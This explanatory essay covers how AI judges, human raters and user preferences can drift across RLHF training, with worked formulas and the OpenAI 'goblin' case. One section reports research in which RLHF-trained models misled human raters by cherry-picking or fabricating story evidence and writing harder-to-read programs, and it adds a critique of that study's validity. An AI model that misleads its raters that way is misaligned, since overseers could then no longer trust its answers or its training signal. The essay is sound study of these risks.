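Developers also train on the output of other companies' models, as Ai2 did when it used GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to two models that train on each other's output. If both train on a high enough share of real data, they settle into a stable state. But more human selection doesn't always bring a model closer to what its users prefer.

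The researchers tested this with two image generators. One model's simulated users preferred warm colors, and the other's preferred cool colors. At first, each model's training data was half selected images and half real images. The researchers then raised the share of selected images to 60% for the model whose users preferred warm colors.

The extra selection increased the warm model's reward when no more than 30% of its model-made data came from the cool model. In a setting with a larger share from the cool model, the reward fell. Some of the added images reflected the preferences of the cool model's users, so the extra data moved the warm model away from what its own users preferred.

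In a separate mathematical simulation, more selection for one model could reduce the other model's alignment. The selection's direct effect on the other model was to improve alignment, but feedback between the two models reversed it.

A developer who adds human-selected data should therefore check whose preferences the data reflects and which model produced the responses. All of these experiments used formulas in place of human users, so they show that such a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

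These results also assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*.

### Better models may make better judges

The main argument against expecting drift is that each new judge is usually more capable than the last. It may detect errors its predecessor missed and follow its instructions more closely. In the formula, d could then shrink or become negative. If each generation removes half a point of bias and the human share is 0.1, a bias of 5 points falls to 0.9 after five generations.

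The evidence for this is good on questions with correct answers. Norman and colleagues found newer judges far more accurate than GPT-4o on JudgeBench. A successor that can check a calculation doesn't have to inherit its judge's arithmetic mistakes. Developers can also add rewards from tests and reference answers, which don't depend on the previous judge.

The evidence is weaker for questions of taste. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 matched human preferences only slightly more often than GPT-4o, although disagreement among the raters may explain why. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so a better successor may still share its predecessor's remaining mistakes.

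A judge can also improve overall while one of its biases gets worse. If it corrects errors on 4% of pairs and makes new errors in favor of long answers on 1%, its agreement rate rises by 3 points. The self-rewarding experiment fits this pattern, since agreement rose while answers more than doubled in length. But a constant preference for length, acting over several rounds, could also have made the answers longer. Developers therefore need to track suspected biases separately from overall agreement.

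### Evidence from deployed models

No developer appears to have published a measurement of how its AI judges' agreement with people changed over several generations of a deployed model line. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the closest public case, a much smaller habit in which the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The word became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of its use to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of those that mentioned goblins. A reward meant to encourage the personality gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

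The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where creature words became more common at nearly the same relative rate during training. Some of the models' responses went into later fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many examples with these words in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI gave Codex, its coding agent, an instruction to suppress the habit.

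This is direct evidence that a reward's small, unintended effect can carry over into later models through reused data. It doesn't show that an AI judge's bias grew from one generation to the next. OpenAI counted words instead of measuring agreement with people, and it doesn't say whether an AI judge produced the reward.

Users and employees noticed the goblin references before any routine evaluation detected them, and once OpenAI knew which words to look for, it could count them. A slight preference for agreeable or overly cautious answers would be harder to notice because it isn't tied to a particular word.

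## When the human standard itself moves

Measuring a judge's drift requires comparing its judgments with human labels, which can also change. Developers rewrite the instructions for raters and hire different people. Raters may consult a language model, work under strain, or believe a fluent answer that is wrong. Using models may also shift people's preferences. Any of these can raise or lower an agreement rate even if the judge stays the same.

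### New instructions in the constitutional AI tests

In 2022, crowdworkers found Anthropic's constitutional model less harmful than a model trained on human harmlessness labels. But Bai and colleagues had changed the instructions between collecting those labels and running the tests. The workers who labeled the training data compared replies only on harm, which probably favored evasive replies. Workers in the tests had to prefer a thoughtful, transparent reply to an evasive one if both were about equally harmless. Anthropic also used different workers for the tests, hiring them through the labeling company Surge AI, whereas the training labels came mainly from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk.

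The human-feedback model had therefore learned to give replies that scored poorly in the tests. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. An automated harm score, however, showed the model becoming less harmful during training.

Changing the instructions given to workers can by itself create a large lead. Suppose two models are equally harmless, so workers who judge only harm split evenly between them, but one model is evasive on 40% of prompts. If workers always follow the new instruction on those prompts and split evenly on the rest, the less evasive model wins 70% of comparisons, a lead of about 147 Elo points.

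The AI judge didn't have this disadvantage, because the researchers could write its principles with the new standard in mind. The tests show that people preferred the model trained with AI feedback under the new instructions, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected for the same goal. To test that, Anthropic could have had workers relabel the old pairs under the new instructions and then trained a second human-feedback model on those labels.

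Lee and colleagues' finding that AI feedback did better on harmlessness also depends on Anthropic's labels, but this problem affects it less. Their raters judged each reply separately, so an evasive reply could still count as harmless.

Changing the raters can change the human standard even if the instructions stay the same. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers rated conversations as more empathic than experts did. Their chance-corrected agreement with the experts ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 across the aspects of empathy, with a median of 0.33. A developer who replaced crowdworkers with experts on such a task could see a judge's agreement rate change sharply. But the test of InstructGPT with new labelers showed that new groups don't always differ this much.

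### Raters who get help from a model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a pre-registered experiment in which 410 annotators marked the themes in quotes from community conversations. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

When annotators didn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority chose 40% of them. When they did, the majority chose 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, that people had based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

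Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

Some raters are easier to influence than others. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with favorable views of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Those with negative views made more corrections and were more accurate overall, though they sometimes changed labels that had been right. Neither experiment used preference pairs, and a person with a strong preference between two answers might be harder to sway.

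Raters can also consult a model without telling anyone. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written by language models, and six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without special treatment. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a separate survey of about 800 people on the research platform Prolific, in which nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. That figure counts everyone who had ever done so, so the share of answers written with a model's help could be much lower.

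The extent of the problem is still disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study by Prolific that found chatbots had not yet infiltrated its surveys. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and hasn't let outside researchers use its detection tool. The study also recruited participants whom Prolific already considered reliable.

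All of this evidence concerns written answers. Researchers most often detect model-written answers by their style or by how quickly they arrive, but a click on the better of two responses has no writing style to examine. Nobody seems to know how many preference labels come from raters who asked a model.

Suppose a judge agrees with unaided people on 78% of pairs, but a third of the raters copy their choices from a model that agrees with the judge 90% of the time. Measured agreement is then 82%. Copying also weakens any correction based on these labels. If those raters copy from the judge itself, a judge with a bias of 6 points appears to have a bias of only 4, and a pipeline that reports a human share of 30% really has one of 20%.

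### Raters under strain

Labeling work can involve long hours and disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that these conditions could change what raters reward. They predict that people under sustained strain will prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, especially on prompts about distress or loneliness.

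Their model of the effect is:

p = p₀ + f · δ

Here p₀ is the usual probability of preferring the comforting response, f is the fraction of labels given under strain, and δ is how much strain changes people's choices. If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 points, the combined preference is 53%. The reward model then learns an extra reward gap of 0.12. With β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the comforting response by 3.3.

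Neither hiring more raters under the same conditions nor checking whether they agree removes the shift, because they may all lean the same way. Ordinary tiredness is less of a problem if it only makes raters careless, because careless errors are mostly random. But it would shift the ratings, as strain does, if tired raters tended to favor one kind of response, such as the one that was quicker to read.

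Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. Documented cases of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. There is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot responses, and none that strain has changed their labels.

A proposed audit uses records a developer may already have. It checks for preferences that change during a work session or as a rater sees more distressing prompts, and for sudden changes when the instructions, the model or the vendor's policies change. If these patterns disappear after controlling for the topic of the prompt and the version of the model and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely. The most direct test would follow individual raters as they see more distressing content, but outside researchers can't get the records this requires.

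### Raters who believe a wrong answer

Raters can also become less accurate because the responses have changed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was correct. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a model argued for one of the answers. Other participants had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

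After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. People accepted the model's wrong answers 41% of the time before training and 65% after. For incorrect programs, the approval rate rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model cherry-picked evidence from the story it was asked about or made evidence up, and it wrote programs that were harder to read.

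Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found a serious flaw. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward the policy for arguing persuasively but not for being correct. The policy itself saw only the opening of each story, which in at least 86% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

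In one of the three setups, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the restored text again, the policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall while its reward rose, which had happened in the original setup. They did not repeat the part with human raters, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people.

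Together, the two studies only weakly support the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But the participants did accept most of the wrong answers when the arguments were persuasive and time was short, so a developer who used the same people, instructions and time limit for both models would have obtained much less accurate labels for the second. If an AI judge accepted the same arguments, its agreement with the raters could even rise. Giving raters more time, tools or reference answers helps, but the developer should then also re-rate some of the old responses under the new conditions.

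### When preferences follow the model

The problems so far concern how well labels record people's preferences. Wei and colleagues consider what happens if the model changes those preferences. They keep Ferbach and colleagues' training loop, in which each model imitates the outputs users picked from the previous one, but let users' preferences move toward whatever the model produces.

The model describes each output x by a list of features, φ(x), and users by a list of weights, w, that says how much they like each feature. An output's reward, r(x), is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. The model's next distribution is:

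p_next(x) = (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · p(x) · H(x)

A share η of the training data consists of outputs that users picked, and the rest comes from a fixed reference set. H(x) is the boost an output gets from being popular. With many candidates to choose from, it is e^(τ·r(x)) divided by the average of e^(τ·r) over the model's outputs, where τ measures how strongly users follow their preferences. Users then adapt:

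w_next = (1 − β) · w + β · φ̄

Here φ̄ is the average of the features in the new model's output, and β is the speed at which people adapt. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, each round moves people's preferences a tenth of the way toward what the model now produces.

Suppose a model gives either gentle or blunt answers, and users like both equally at first. The model happens to give gentle answers 55% of the time. With τ = 5, β = 0.1 and no reference data, the equations give:

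| Rounds of training | Gentle answers from the model | How often users pick gentle over blunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 70% | 61% |
| 8 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 89% |

If the model had started with 45% gentle answers, users would have come to prefer blunt ones just as strongly. Wei and colleagues call this lock-in. They prove that, without reference data, the system can settle on any single output, and that an output will take over if its initial share is large enough. For outputs with no features in common, the proof requires a share of at least seven eighths, but the example shows that a much smaller lead can be enough.

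With enough reference data, the system settles at the same point wherever it started. In the example, if 90% of the training data comes from a reference set with equal numbers of gentle and blunt answers, the model quickly returns to an even split. If only half does, the share of gentle answers settles at about 73%, or at 27% if the model first leaned toward blunt ones. The reference set has to supply more than about 71% of the training data to bring the model back to an even split from any starting point.

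The general proof needs far more reference data than that. Its condition is:

η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

with L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). Even if users choose almost at random, less than a sixth of the training data can consist of their picks. At τ = 5, the limit is below one part in ten billion. The researchers describe these constants as worst cases, and their experiments were stable well outside the guaranteed range.

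### What the experiments show about people

The main experiment used an image generator and ten types of object, such as airplanes, cats and frogs. A formula simulated the users' preferences. When the initial preference was for airplanes and there was no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the initial preference was for cats, cats came to dominate. With 90% reference data, the mix stayed nearly even in both cases.

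These runs provide little evidence about changing preferences, because the simulated users' preferences hardly changed. They adapted by 1% per round, so about 82% of the original preference remained after 20 rounds. Users with a fixed preference for airplanes would have produced much the same result. Wei and colleagues also tried other rates and found that the rate mainly affected how fast preferences changed.

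A further experiment shows that the choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images. A reference set designed for this goal achieved it while supplying a third of the training data, but an evenly mixed set failed even when it supplied half.

The theory assumes that one set of weights can represent all users and that users' preferences always move toward what they see. Real users differ from one another, encounter things other than the model's output, and can tire of a style. The researchers discuss mixed groups of users and more complicated responses as extensions, but boredom would reverse the effect.

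They cite three studies as evidence that models influence people. One found that an opinionated writing assistant shifted users' views on the topic, another that help from a language model changes the tone and meaning of what people write, and the third that stories written with AI help resemble each other more. These studies make it plausible that models affect their users, but none shows that people come to prefer the kind of response they see most often, which the second equation requires. A direct test would assign people to different chatbots for several months, then have them all compare the same pairs of responses.

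### Frozen and refreshed test sets

A developer who tests every new judge on the same human-labeled pairs can be sure that changes in the score come from the judge. But as the set ages, its responses no longer come from the current policy, and some of its labels become wrong. If South Africa gets a new president, an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa will deserve to win only if it also advises checking a recent source.

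New pairs with new labels avoid this problem, but then the judge, people's preferences and the responses can all change at once. Suppose a judge agreed with people on 78% of pairs last year, and its successor agrees with them on 74% this year. The new judge may be worse, people may want something different, or the new policy's responses may be harder to compare.

The developer can separate these explanations by having this year's raters label last year's pairs. Both judges' verdicts on those pairs are also needed, so it is worth saving the old judge's verdicts before it is retired. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

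| What changed | Old judge, old pairs, new labels | New judge, old pairs, old labels | New judge, old pairs, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| The people | 74% | 78% | 74% |
| The responses | 78% | 78% | 78% |

In practice, more than one cause may contribute. If the new judge scores 77% with the old labels and 75% with the new ones, the change of judge accounts for one point of the fall, the change in people's labels for two, and the change in responses for the last one.

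Replacing an AI judge can change the standard being applied. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared how severely 34 AI raters rated online comments. Severity correlated with a general index of model capability at 0.52, so a more capable judge may be stricter even when people's standards haven't changed.

If people do seem to have changed, the developer should check that the new raters aren't simply more careless. This takes two new labels per pair, along with two old ones. If p is the share of last year's raters who would prefer the first response and q is this year's share, then:

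average of (p − q)² = (old–old agreement + new–new agreement) / 2 − old–new agreement

Suppose two raters from the same year agree 73% of the time in either year, but an old and a new rater agree only 71% of the time. The average squared change in the share of raters preferring a given response is then 0.02, or a typical change of 14 points per pair. A two-point gap in agreement can reflect large changes on individual pairs, some in opposite directions. If the new raters also agree less with each other, carelessness is a more likely explanation.

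Detecting a four-point change in how people label takes about 1,300 relabeled pairs, if old and new labels differ on 27% of them. That is much cheaper than rebuilding a training set. To separate the effect of new instructions from the effect of new raters, a lab can have half of the raters follow the old instructions. Anthropic could have done this in 2022 with its Surge AI workers. The method doesn't help if the new raters secretly consult a model, so at least some of them should work under supervision.

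### Corruption or learning

A developer who could perfectly measure how people have changed still wouldn't know which labels to use, because the new preferences may be better than the old ones.

People's preferences can change as they learn from using a model. Anthropic's early crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, but someone who has clicked on enough dead links may start to prefer a reply that admits uncertainty. A judge held to the older labels would keep rewarding the links. Anthropic's new instructions were also a deliberate improvement, made after the company saw the results of the old ones. A developer who treated every departure from the original labels as an error would have to treat the evasive replies of 2022 as correct.

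But approval is poor evidence of quality if the model created the preference it now satisfies. In the example with gentle and blunt answers, users came to strongly prefer one kind only because the model happened to give slightly more of it at the start. They would have been equally satisfied with the other kind if the model had started by giving more of that. A developer who follows users' latest labels will see high approval either way, and may take it as proof that the model has improved.

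A preference shouldn't be dismissed just because a model influenced it. People also get their tastes from teachers, books and friends, and a company that could discard any preference formed through exposure to a model could overrule its users whenever it liked.

In some cases the facts show that people were wrong, as when they sincerely accepted wrong answers about a story. For the rest, it helps to know why the preference changed. If people changed their minds because they discovered something, such as that the links don't work, others should change theirs too once they hear the reason. If the change came only from familiarity, it should be strongest among heavy users of one model and fade when they switch to another. Developers could test both predictions with the old pairs. But if users of different chatbots each come to prefer their own chatbot's style, no test can show which style is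 right, and the developer has to choose whose labels to train on.
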